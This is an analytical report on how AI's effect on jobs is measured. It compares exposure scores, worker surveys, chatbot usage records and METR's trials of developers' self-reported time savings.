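Workers can also run this kind of test on their own work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), a researcher chose three tasks that staff had done and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each one. The test was whether the researcher would use the result.

| Task | What AI produced | Even chance of success by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
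| Write an article from survey data | A readable draft with so many small errors that rewriting seemed easier | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article onto two websites | Most of the text on one site, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

The dates are the researcher's own forecasts. For the article, the researcher allowed for two rounds of comments, as in the test, where the AI received about 40 in total.

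The third result surprised the researcher most. One AI agent struggled even to copy and paste the text when moving an article, a tedious task that takes about two hours and sounds easy for AI. The researcher also expected AI to master the website before the article, despite finding the article easier. A worker who judges AI's ability by how hard a task feels could therefore overestimate or underestimate it.

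This is one person's experience with deliberately difficult tasks, the judge knew that AI had done the work, and the models are now ten months old. But the method is easy enough to repeat. Epoch AI suggests that economists, lawyers and others try it with three regular tasks that take up much of their time. If they kept the instructions and files, they could rerun the test on each new model.

The researcher sees GDPval's high scores as a sign of the test's limits, because AI had matched professionals on it while AI's economic effects remained small. But firms need time to adopt new tools, so slow economic effects don't show that the graders were wrong. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) links larger gains on GDPval to faster growth in business use. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026),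 the correlation was 0.34 across 19 departments. With so few departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the evidence for this link is weak.

### Do the judgements match exposure scores?

At the level of broad job families, the MIT results look almost like exposure rankings turned upside down:

| Job family | Responses usable unedited | Average task length (hours) |
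|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 |
| Construction and extraction | 68.4% | 12.1 |
| Production | 67.9% | 3.3 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 |

Exposure measures usually put office jobs near the top and construction near the bottom. Task length doesn't explain the reversal, since construction and business tasks take about the same amount of time but differ by 13 percentage points.

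The screening probably explains much of this. An exposure score depends on how many of an occupation's tasks AI can help with, while the MIT success rate covers only tasks that already passed that kind of test. For example, if 90% of a lawyer's tasks and 20% of a mechanic's pass the screening, and AI succeeds on half of the lawyer's tasks that pass and 69% of the mechanic's, it can do 45% of all the lawyer's tasks and about 14% of the mechanic's, so the lawyer's job is still far more exposed.

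Workers may also judge AI output by different standards. A lawyer may reject a contract over one bad clause, while a mechanic may accept any clear repair report. Even a response that needs editing could halve the time a task takes, which is enough for the task to count as exposed under the 2023 rubric.

None of this shows that exposure scores are right about individual tasks. To test that, researchers would need to compare how often workers accept AI's output on tasks with different exposure labels within the same occupation. If workers accepted it no more often for E1 tasks than for E0 tasks, that would be evidence against the labels.

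GDPval does allow a rough check of what halving the time would take. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that a professional tries the AI once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

The task took an average of 404 minutes by hand, and reviewing an AI result took an average of 109. GPT-5 produced a result in about 4.5 minutes, and 39% of its results were good enough. If workers review each result and do the task by hand when the result isn't good enough, the average time is 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. To halve the time, about 78% of the results would have to be good enough.

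GPT-5.5 would pass that test on GDPval's tasks if its 84.9% is a fair estimate of w. This supports the idea that AI can meet the rubric's threshold on well-specified office work, but only if the worker doesn't have to spend hours gathering the context first. The formula is too harsh in counting a rejected result as worthless, since graders most often described GPT-5's losing entries as acceptable but weaker. But it also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes, and graders called about 3% of the losing entries catastrophic.

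### Adding a demonstration to the interview

In question 8 of the model protocol, the interviewer asks whether a particular AI system could do a task today. The interviewer could then show the worker what that system produced for a realistic example and repeat the question. Any change in the answer would show how much the worker's first judgement depended on not knowing what AI can do.

Suppose the interviewer has AI process ten of the payroll clerk's time sheets, two of which have hours missing. If the AI reads the handwriting correctly but guesses the missing hours, the clerk can point to the exact step that still needs a phone call, which is far more useful than a lower rating on a five-point scale.

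But a single demonstration can mislead workers. If AI succeeds on 60% of examples, 40% of workers will see it fail and may conclude that it can't do the task. With two examples, only 16% would see it fail both times, if the results are independent. The interviewer should also show the first result the AI produces, because picking the best of several would make it look more reliable than it is.

Some workers will approve a neat document without checking it. Mertens and colleagues excluded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks, implausible answers and other quality problems. An interviewer could plant an error in one example to see who finds it, and include another example made by a person to see how strictly each worker judges human work.

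The main drawback of showing workers AI output in an interview is the time it takes. Reading 700 words takes about three minutes, and checking them properly might take ten, so one example for each of four tasks would add roughly 40 minutes. GDPval's average review time of nearly two hours suggests that work with several files would take much longer. Confidential records and in-house software are also hard to bring into an interview, and GDPval excludes tasks that need them.

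Seeing AI do a task could also change how workers feel about automating it. An impressive result may make them keener to hand the task over, or more worried about losing their jobs. Interviewers should therefore ask about both before the demonstration. If later questions cover the same subjects, they should show the demonstration to only a random half of participants.

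## Do workers' views or exposure scores predict who uses AI?

A worker may think AI could halve the time a task takes and still do the task without it. To find out how often this happens, researchers need exposure scores, workers' views and data on AI use for the same people. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) combined all three in a survey of about 18,000 people in Denmark.

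### Danish workers and ChatGPT

Between November 2023 and January 2024, Statistics Denmark invited about 100,000 people in 11 occupations to take a survey. The occupations included accountants, journalists, office clerks and teachers, and each had at least one task with direct exposure (E1) under the 2023 rubric. The economists linked the answers to official registers of age, earnings and work experience. Only 18% of those invited completed the survey, which could have skewed the results. To check, the economists randomly varied the prize for taking part. Larger prizes attracted more people without noticeably changing the answers, so people who were harder to persuade probably held similar views.

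Participants saw six tasks from their occupation. They judged whether ChatGPT could halve the time each one took, first for an average colleague and later for themselves. They also said whether they planned to use ChatGPT for each task in the next two weeks, and a follow-up survey asked whether they had. The expert scores came from a GPT model applying the rubric. Humlum and Vestergaard rated all 66 tasks themselves and agreed with every label the model gave.

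At the time of the study, 41% of participants had used ChatGPT for work, and 29% had done so in the past two weeks. On average, participants thought ChatGPT could halve the time an average colleague would spend on 37% of the tasks, and the time they themselves would spend on 32%. Workers and experts agreed on the ranking of 78% of the tasks.

Every occupation in the survey was exposed, so the results can't show how well the experts' scores separate users from non-users in the whole workforce. The results are much better evidence about workers' own beliefs.

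### How closely does use follow belief?

Humlum and Vestergaard call workers' estimates of time savings "only a weak predictor" of use. In an earlier version, *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024), they wrote that these estimates "correlate with" use. Both descriptions are defensible, and the main coefficients are the same in both versions.

Expecting ChatGPT to halve a task's time had a correlation of 0.19 with having used it for that task and 0.27 with planning to use it. Both correlations are low, but they could hardly have been high, because people had used ChatGPT for only about 10% of the tasks and expected it to halve the time on 32%. Even if they had used it only where they expected it to halve the time, the correlation with use would have been about 0.47.

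Men had used ChatGPT for 23% of the tasks where they expected large savings and 8% of the others. For women, the figures were 13% and 4%. Both groups were about three times as likely to have used it where they expected large savings, but they had not used it for most of those tasks.

Previous use was a better guide to people's plans than belief. This table shows the share of tasks for which they planned to use ChatGPT in the next two weeks:

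| | Expected it to halve the time | Expected small or no savings |
|---|---|---|
| Had used ChatGPT before | 36.3% | 8.3% |
| Had never used it | 3.3% | 0.5% |

Some of the gap between people's beliefs and their plans arises because they didn't expect to do certain tasks at all in the next two weeks. This was true of about a fifth of the tasks with large expected savings.

In these comparisons, using ChatGPT may itself have changed people's beliefs. The follow-up survey avoids this problem. Workers who thought ChatGPT could halve the time for all six tasks went on to use it, on average, for about 10 percentage points more of the tasks over the next two weeks than colleagues who thought it could do so for none. That is a large difference when the average was 8%, but even the most convinced workers did most of their tasks without ChatGPT.

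### What stopped them?

When people didn't plan to use ChatGPT despite expecting large savings, the survey asked why. They most often said that they needed training (42%) or that their employer restricted its use (36%). Fewer than 9% feared becoming redundant or dependent on the technology. The reasons differed a good deal between occupations:

| Occupation | Tasks where workers expected large savings for themselves | Share of these they expected to do without ChatGPT | Most common reason |
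|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advisers | 43% | 82% | Employer restrictions (61%) |
| Marketing professionals | 41% | 39% | Employer restrictions (38%) |
| Office clerks | 36% | 62% | Need for training (45%) |
| Software developers | 28% | 35% | Employer restrictions (48%) |
| Journalists | 21% | 48% | Need for training (61%) |
| Teachers | 19% | 61% | Need for training (66%) |

Workers' expectations did not predict which of two occupations used ChatGPT more. Financial advisers expected large savings on twice as many tasks as journalists did, but fewer than 20% of advisers had used ChatGPT for work, compared with about 64% of journalists.

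Among journalists who held back from using ChatGPT despite expecting large time savings, 24% said it would make the work less enjoyable. In customer service, 24% feared that ChatGPT would replace them, a far higher share than in most of the other occupations.

People who say they need training may sometimes just not have got round to trying ChatGPT, since it requires little technical skill. But 13% of people who had already used it and expected large savings gave the same reason, perhaps because they knew how to write a prompt but not how to fit the answers into their work.

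The gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT is further evidence that workers need more than a belief that it saves time to start using it. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work, and 12 points less likely when the economists compared people in the same workplace with similar tasks. But women and men expected large time savings for an average colleague on almost the same share of tasks, 37.1% and 37.8%. Women were less certain of their estimates, but this explained only a small part of the gap in use. They were also more likely to say they needed training, while men more often mentioned employer restrictions and confidential data.

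### Changing beliefs without changing use

Humlum and Vestergaard also ran an experiment to test whether workers' beliefs about AI affect their use of it. They showed about 6,000 randomly chosen participants their own answers next to the experts' rating of each task, with a short explanation. A control group of about the same size saw only their own answers.

Workers who saw the experts' ratings moved their beliefs about 15% of the way toward the experts' view, and more than half of this shift remained two weeks later. But they were no more likely to have used ChatGPT in those two weeks than workers who hadn't seen the ratings. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that obstacles such as employer restrictions and lack of training prevented people from acting on their new beliefs.

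That may be true, but the experiment was too weak to show it. If the 10-point difference between convinced and unconvinced colleagues were entirely due to their beliefs, closing 15% of the gap would raise use by only about 1.6 points (0.149 × 0.104), even among people who had underestimated ChatGPT on every task. That is less than the estimate's standard error of 1.9 points, so the experiment would probably have found no significant effect even if beliefs mattered as much as the correlation implies.

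A stronger test would give a random half of an employer's staff two hours of training in using AI for their own tasks, or permission to use an approved tool with client data. The employer could then check whether AI use matches workers' beliefs more closely in that half than in the other.

### How many people use AI now?

The Danish figures cover the first year or so of ChatGPT, when the free version ran on GPT-3.5. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of US workers used generative AI for their job in May 2026. In South Korea, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* puts the share at 51.8%. The surveys cover different populations, so the figures don't give a precise growth rate. The American figure is probably a little low, because people may not notice AI built into other software.

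Bick and colleagues also measure use by task. Since August 2025, their survey has shown each worker the ten most important O\*NET activities for their occupation. Workers tick the ones they do, and then the ones that generative AI regularly helps with. These are some of the results from four rounds of the survey:

| Occupation or activity | Share using generative AI |
|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 87.3% |
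| Personal financial advisers | 79.7% |
| Janitors and building cleaners | 13.8% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% |
| Reading documents to gather technical information | 61.3% |
| Preparing research reports | 60.7% |
| Recording service or repair activities | 0.0% |

Financial advisers were among the least frequent AI users in Denmark and are among the most frequent in the United States. The occupations may not match exactly, but the difference is a good reason not to assume that low use in 2023 is a fixed feature of a job.

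No respondents used AI to record repairs, which is surprising because WORKBank's workers put record-keeping near the top of the tasks they wanted to hand over. But an activity needed only 20 responses to appear in the results, and if none of 20 people use AI for something, the true share of users could still be as high as 14%.

Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". In about four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use generative AI, but for any given activity, no more than 70% of the workers who do it use AI for it.

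### What do chat records count?

AI companies can also study how people use AI without asking them. For its Economic Index, Anthropic matches conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) reports high usage for coding and data analysis, and lower usage for tasks that depend on scattered information or complex regulation.

Usage records avoid the errors that poor memory and embarrassment cause in workers' own reports, but they are difficult to classify. The classification software has the text of a conversation but usually not the user's occupation. If the payroll clerk at the building firm asks a chatbot to tidy up a message about missing hours, the software may classify the task as editing documents, and the clerk's work then counts towards an editor's job.

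Bick and colleagues find signs that this happens often. In OpenAI's data, more than 15% of chats fall under "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that activity. Bick and colleagues also compared their survey with records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and no two of the four sources correlated above 0.4 across tasks. The ten most common tasks made up 46–61% of use in the chat records but only 22% in the survey.

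Massenkoff and McCrory turn Claude's records into an index called observed exposure. As Mouchel and colleagues describe it, the calculation has three steps:

1. A task scores zero if it has fewer than 100 work-related requests, or if its beta from the 2023 rubric is below 0.5.
2. Any other task gets a score between 0.5 and 1. The score is higher if people mostly have Claude do the task for them, and lower if they mostly work on it together with Claude.
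3. The occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the estimated time each task takes.

An invented version of the payroll job shows how this works:

| Task | Share of time | Requests | Beta | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute wages | 0.5 | 400 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Explain payslips to staff | 0.3 | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| Settle disputes over hours | 0.2 | 900 | 0 | 0 |

The occupation's score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Forty more requests about payslips could raise it to 0.64, but the 900 requests about disputes add nothing to it because raters in 2023 didn't think a language model could help with them. The score also doesn't measure how many payroll clerks use Claude, since a task with 100 requests can score as high as one with 100,000.

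### How far does use fall short of exposure?

Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched to Claude's records have an observed exposure above zero. Under the 2023 ratings, roughly 55% of all tasks have a beta of at least 0.5, which the rubric requires for a positive score. If the matched tasks are typical, Claude's users have passed the threshold of 100 requests on about one in seven of those tasks.

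Some of this very large gap comes from the choice of provider. For example, lawyers may use specialised legal services instead of Claude, and some employers may have bought a competitor's product.

The choice of records also changes the results for whole occupations. Anthropic's first index found that about 4% of occupations used AI for at least three-quarters of their tasks. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) puts the figure at 0.4%, using a public collection of chatbot conversations called WildChat. A smaller set of conversations tends to miss rare tasks, so this tenfold difference may be due as much to the data as to actual AI use.

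Surveys show more clearly which occupations use AI less than their exposure scores predict. In the American data, clerical and administrative workers tend to use it much less than predicted. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have weaker technology skills or face stricter rules on compliance and privacy. Jobs with low exposure but high use tend to offer a lot of autonomy. Workers who decide how they work can presumably try a new tool without asking permission, and they may benefit more from getting extra work done.

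### Do people use AI where they want automation?

Shao and colleagues compared WORKBank's ratings with records of Claude use. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation made up only 1.26% of that use. Unless we know how many people work in those occupations, this figure is weak evidence of a mismatch between what workers want and what AI does for them.

The ten occupations' 1.26% share of Claude use is two and a half times their share of US workers if they employ 0.5% of those workers, but only a quarter of it if they employ 5%. As a very rough guide, ten occupations are 1.1% of the 923 in O\*NET, so 1.26% is about what one would expect if all occupations were the same size and used Claude equally.

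There are other problems with the comparison:

- Shares have to add up to 100%. If programmers send Claude a huge number of requests, every other occupation's share shrinks, even if everyone in it uses Claude daily.
- One provider's users don't represent all workers.
- Classifiers may credit the work to the wrong occupation. When a tax preparer uses Claude to schedule appointments, which is the task with the highest desire rating in WORKBank, the request could easily count as a secretary's.

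A better comparison would use the share of workers in each occupation who use AI, which Bick and colleagues publish. An even better one would ask the same people how much they want AI to do a task and, a few months later, whether they use it for that task. The Danish survey did this for beliefs about time savings, but not for desire.

### How much does exposure explain?

Bick and colleagues compared the AI adoption rates they measured with several exposure scores. Depending on the score, exposure explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations, and between 7% and 44% across tasks. Alpha, which counts only what a language model can do in a chat window, was among the weaker predictors for occupations.

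The best score leaves almost half of the variation unexplained, and survey noise is unlikely to be the main reason. Occupations' adoption rates correlated at about 0.8 between survey rounds, so averages over four rounds should be quite reliable, at least for occupations with enough respondents.

*Artificial Intelligence & Labor* (2026), a personal research blog, reports that no exposure score explains more than about 13% of the variation in recorded Claude use across 586 occupations. The rank correlations are much stronger, at 0.49 to 0.64. The scores therefore rank occupations by Claude use reasonably well, but they poorly predict how much more one occupation uses Claude than another.

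Exposure appears to predict AI use far better in comparisons between countries. In *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), exposure explains 77% of the variation between countries in use of Claude, 81% for ChatGPT and 61% for Microsoft's measure of AI adoption. But countries with many exposed office jobs also tend to be richer and have better internet access, which probably explains some of the apparent effect of exposure.

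A score based on occupation can explain little of the variation in whether individual workers use AI, because most of that variation is between people in the same occupation. Going by the spread of adoption rates that Bick and colleagues report, even a score that predicted every occupation's rate perfectly would explain only about 18% of it. A score that explained half of the variation between occupations would explain about 9%.

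*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) finds that occupational exposure is a "strong and robust predictor" of whether individual Europeans use generative AI at work. Exposure can still leave most individual cases unexplained, even if it shifts the odds a lot on average.

Experience with AI seems to explain some of the rest. In the American survey, people who have used AI longer use it for more tasks. People whose jobs include a task that AI is commonly used for are also more likely to use it for their other tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest that people put in the effort to learn AI for one obvious purpose and then find other uses for it. If so, AI use could keep spreading within occupations even if the technology stopped improving.

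### Comparing AI with the worker

An exposure score shows whether AI could speed up a task, but an employer also has to consider what it costs to have the task done now. In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) used a representative survey of German employees to build an index that includes these costs. It compares AI's productivity on a task, relative to the cost of using it, with the worker's productivity relative to the wage.

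Suppose two clerks each earn €30 an hour. One writes ten letters an hour, so each letter costs €3 in wages, and the other writes five, so each costs €6. With AI, a letter costs €4, including the time to check it. The task has the same exposure score for both clerks, but AI is worth using only for the second clerk's letters. Economists call this comparative advantage, because it depends on how AI compares with the particular worker, not on how good AI is in general.

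The index accounts for almost 60% of the variation in AI use across German occupations, compared with 14% for exposure alone. The two approaches give substantially different results for about 30% of workers.

The improvement is impressive but probably overstated. Lindenlaub and colleagues infer the cost of using AI for each task from where people have adopted it, because they can't observe the cost directly. The index therefore contains information about the adoption it is meant to explain. The inferred costs may also include different obstacles, such as an employer's ban, a lack of training or a dislike of AI, which would call for different remedies. A fairer test would estimate the costs from one year's survey and use them to predict which occupations take up AI the following year.

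## How accurately do workers report their own AI use and time saved?

Surveys of AI use depend on workers remembering what they used and being willing to admit it. Questions about time saved are harder to answer, because workers have to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI. Few studies have checked workers' answers against records, and the best of them covers only software developers.

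### What 1,250 people told an AI interviewer

The AI-led interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025 covered 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Each interview took about 10 to 15 minutes, and the work had three stages:

1. **Planning.** Claude drafted the questions and the order of the conversation from the research goals, and human researchers edited the plan.
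2. **Interviewing.** Claude followed the plan in a live text chat but could adapt its questions to the answers.
3. **Analysis.** A researcher worked with Claude to draw findings and quotations from the transcripts. A separate AI tool grouped the transcripts by theme and counted how many people raised each one.

In an accompanying survey, 86% of the general sample said that AI saves them time, but this doesn't show how much. In the interviews, 69% mentioned stigma around using AI, so surveys may also miss some users.

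In the interviews, 65% of participants described AI's main role in their work as augmentation, and 35% described it as automation. Anthropic's records of Claude use showed 47% augmentation and 49% automation, with the rest unclassified. The difference could mean that people exaggerate their own part in the work. Anthropic comes close to saying this in its list of limitations, where it mentions a "gap between perception and practice".

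But the interview figures count people, while the usage figures count tasks. Suppose 65 of 100 workers mainly collaborate with AI, and each does so in seven of ten weekly conversations. The other 35 mainly hand work over to it, and each collaborates in three of 14 weekly conversations. All 100 describe their main way of working correctly, but only 560 of their 1,140 conversations, or 49%, are collaborative. The share in Claude's records is also 49% when unclassified tasks are excluded.

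So the whole gap could arise without anyone misreporting. Anthropic could test this fairly easily by counting each Claude user once, based on what happens in most of their conversations.

### Five explanations and how to test them

Anthropic offers five possible explanations, none of which is the difference between counting people and counting tasks. Each would need different data:

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
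|---|---|
| The interviewees differ from the people in the usage records | Interviews with people who also share their Claude records |
| People rework Claude's answers after the chat ends | Screen recordings, or a comparison of the answer with the finished document |
| People use different AI products for different tasks | A week of conversations from every product each person uses |
| People describe their habits inaccurately | Questions about one recent conversation, checked against its transcript |
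| People see their use as more collaborative than their conversations suggest | Workers and independent coders classifying the same conversations |

When workers and coders disagree about whether AI use was collaboration or automation, it is hard to tell whether the workers misreported their use or define the terms differently unless they reread their own transcripts. Suppose a payroll clerk tells an interviewer that AI is mostly a partner, then rereads ten of their conversations and classifies eight as automation. The first answer came from poor memory or a wish to look good. If the clerk still calls all ten collaborative, because deciding what to ask took some thought, the clerk and the coders mean different things by "collaborative".

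People in creative jobs also had trouble saying how much of their work AI did. All 125 wanted to stay in control of their work, but many described moments when AI made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". It isn't clear what these percentages measure, because some contributions, such as rejecting 20 AI sketches and keeping one, have no obvious unit.

### Developers who felt faster but were slower

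*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR that provides a much better test of estimated time savings. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one.

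| | Change in time when the developer could use AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

For a task that takes an hour without AI, the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time to 48 minutes, when it had raised it to about 71 minutes. The size of the slowdown is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%), but even the low end is far from the 20% saving the developers believed in.

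Developers wrote down how long they spent on each task, so the measured times were themselves mostly self-reports. For tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on the developers' reports and 25% based on the recordings. This doesn't prove that every report was accurate, because a bias that affected all the reports equally would cancel out in the comparison. Still, it suggests that developers could report the time they spent well enough. They went wrong when they compared it with the time they would have spent without AI.

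They also had a decent idea of which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't.

The developers may have made this mistake because AI made the work feel easier, as some of them reported. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, the AI code editor most of them had used during it. Their final estimate was also close to their original forecast, so some may have been repeating what they had expected.

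The trial covered few people, and its conditions were difficult for AI because the projects were large and old and the developers knew them extremely well. I wouldn't use the 19% figure to predict how AI affects developers now. The finding that people can be wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down probably depends less on the tools of early 2025, but I'd like to see it repeated in another occupation.

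### When people won't work without AI

In August 2025, METR started trying to repeat the trial with newer tools, using 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why the trial design no longer worked well in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. For the ten developers who had taken part before, tasks took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

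METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from \$150 to \$50 an hour may have put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven and 60% on the other three. The average saving is 21.5%. If the developer leaves those three out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

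AI agents also make it less clear what counts as time spent on a task. A developer might give an agent 20 minutes of attention over an hour and do something else for the other 40 minutes. One person could honestly report that the task took 20 minutes, and another that it took an hour.

A newer pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares two AI models, so no one has to work without AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for training an AI model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covers only one task and doesn't measure how much time either model saves compared with no AI, but it suggests that estimates of time saved go out of date quickly.

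### Three times as fast, but how much more valuable?

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

Workers can honestly report either a large time saving or none, because people use AI for things they would otherwise skip. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten. Compared with building it without AI, the researcher saved nine hours. But if the researcher would never have built it without AI, they worked an extra hour that week and gained a dashboard of minor value.

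Estimates based on records of the work have this problem too. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long work that engineers had done with AI would have taken them without it. It treats the result as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. METR (2026) used transcripts to estimate time savings of 1.5x to 13x for seven of its technical staff on tasks they did with a coding agent, and calls this a "soft upper bound" for similar reasons.

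METR also looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The most common sign of a careless response was time shares that added up to 150% or more, as the clinic coordinator's did.

METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, they may have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less. An experiment could test the effect of knowing about the trial by telling a random half of respondents about it before they answer. If that half gave much lower estimates, it would show that this knowledge strongly affects people's answers, but not which half's estimates were more accurate.

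### From minutes a day to a share of the week

Outside software, most figures for time saved come from surveys alone. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reports on a second Danish survey, from late 2024, of about 25,000 workers in the same 11 occupations as the first. Users reported saving an average of 25 minutes on each day they used an AI chatbot, which came to 2.8% of their working hours. The saving ranged from 0.6% for teachers whose schools didn't encourage AI use to 6.8% for marketing professionals whose employers did.

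The typical user turned to a chatbot only every third or fourth day, so the share of weekly work time saved is much smaller than the daily saving suggests. Suppose the payroll clerk works five eight-hour days, uses AI on two of them, and saves 25 minutes on each. If the clerk later spends 20 minutes correcting the AI's mistakes and doesn't count that time, the clerk will report saving 50 minutes that week when the real saving was 30.

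| Quantity | Calculation | Share of working time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on a day of use | 25 / 480 | 5.2% |
| Saving over the week | (2 × 25) / 2,400 | 2.1% |
| After subtracting corrections | (2 × 15) / 2,400 | 1.3% |
| Average over all clerks, if half use AI this way | 1.25% / 2 | 0.6% |

All four figures describe the same clerk's experience, and a headline could use any of them.

Multiplying workers' average days of AI use by their average time saved per day of use can also give the wrong weekly saving. Suppose one clerk uses AI five days a week and saves 40 minutes each day, while another uses it one day a week and saves ten minutes. Their averages are three days of use and 25 minutes saved per day of use, which suggests 75 minutes a week. But they save 200 and ten minutes a week, an average of 105. Because frequent users may also save more each day they use AI, researchers should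 calculate each person's weekly saving before averaging.

Other surveys found savings of a similar size. Humlum and Vestergaard cite an American survey in which users saved 5.4% of their working time. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* reports that workers in South Korea who had used generative AI in the past week saved 3.8%. Because 37.4% of workers had done so, the average saving across the whole workforce was 1.4%.

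Similar numbers from three countries are mildly reassuring, but workers in all three could be making the same mistake. If Danish office workers misjudged AI as badly as METR's developers did, AI could easily be slowing them down. I doubt the error is that large for someone drafting routine letters, but these surveys can't rule it out.

### Minutes that people forget to subtract

Workers can easily leave checking and correcting out of their estimates of time saved, because these often happen later and feel like ordinary work. Humlum and Vestergaard describe a writing experiment in which people with ChatGPT spent about three minutes before pasting in a large block of text, then 14 minutes editing it. They took about 17 minutes in total, compared with 27 for people without ChatGPT, a saving of 37%. Someone who remembered only the first three minutes would think AI had saved 24 minutes, or 89%.

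When developers in METR's first trial could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. A mathematician in the Anthropic interviews said that checking the output used up all the time AI had saved.

A worker's report of time saved can leave out the time a colleague spends checking the work. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied records of software work at 718 firms and found that after firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and a larger share of code updates needed revision. For example, a programmer could truthfully report saving an hour while a reviewer lost 20 minutes, and a survey of AI users would record only the hour.

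*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), an update of the Danish study, found that 35% of workers' new AI-related tasks involved reviewing the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% also had new work because of AI, largely monitoring and responding to students' use of it. Surveys of time saved should therefore include non-users and ask them about time lost.

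### One task supplies most of the saving

Respondents to the Korean survey reported the time they saved on each task separately. About half of the users had saved almost nothing. Among those who saved time, the task with the largest saving accounted for about 70% of a user's total on average. For someone who saves 3.8% of a 40-hour week, or 91 minutes, about 64 minutes would come from that one task.

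The top task's 70% share of the time saved is a little less striking than it sounds. Users reported on about three tasks each, so the top task would account for a third of the total even if the savings were equal. Random errors also push the share up, because the largest of several noisy answers tends to be too large. Still, the savings seem concentrated, so an interviewer would probably learn more by going through the top task step by step than by asking for a weekly total.

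It is much less clear how workers use the saved time. In the Danish update, 85% of users said they moved it to other tasks, while fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. The Korean researchers conclude that workers mainly take the gain as leisure during working hours. The results may differ partly because of the questions. The Danish survey asked people directly how they used the time, and few will tell a government statistics office that they spent it on breaks. The Korean researchers calculated leisure from workers' reports of their total and active hours.

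The Korean conclusion also goes further than the data. It relies on a correlation of only 0.008 between time saved and change in output. People had to estimate their current output relative to a pre-AI level of 100, which is difficult, and noise in their answers would pull the correlation towards zero. The correlation could also be zero if everybody produced 10% more. The share of work time spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week, well short of 91 minutes.

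Official records can't establish whether workers report their time savings accurately. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbot use on recorded hours or earnings two years after ChatGPT's launch, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. But if workers fill the saved time with other tasks or breaks, their recorded hours stay the same.

### Which answers hold up best?

I would trust workers' answers most when they concern recent events and don't require an imagined comparison. Workers asked whether they used AI last week, and for what, only have to remember and be willing to say. This view rests more on reasoning than on direct tests. A proper test would compare each person's answers with their own usage records.

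| Self-report | How sturdy? | A better way to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the worker used AI | Fairly sturdy, but stigma may hide some use | Name the products, including AI built into office software |
| Which task it was for | Fairly sturdy, but people label tasks differently | Have the worker open a recent conversation and describe the task |
| How long a finished task took | Fairly sturdy if the worker notes it straight away | Ask for working time, including prompts, checks and corrections |
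| Whether AI saved time, and how much | Weak, since METR's developers got the direction wrong | Compare similar tasks done with and without AI |
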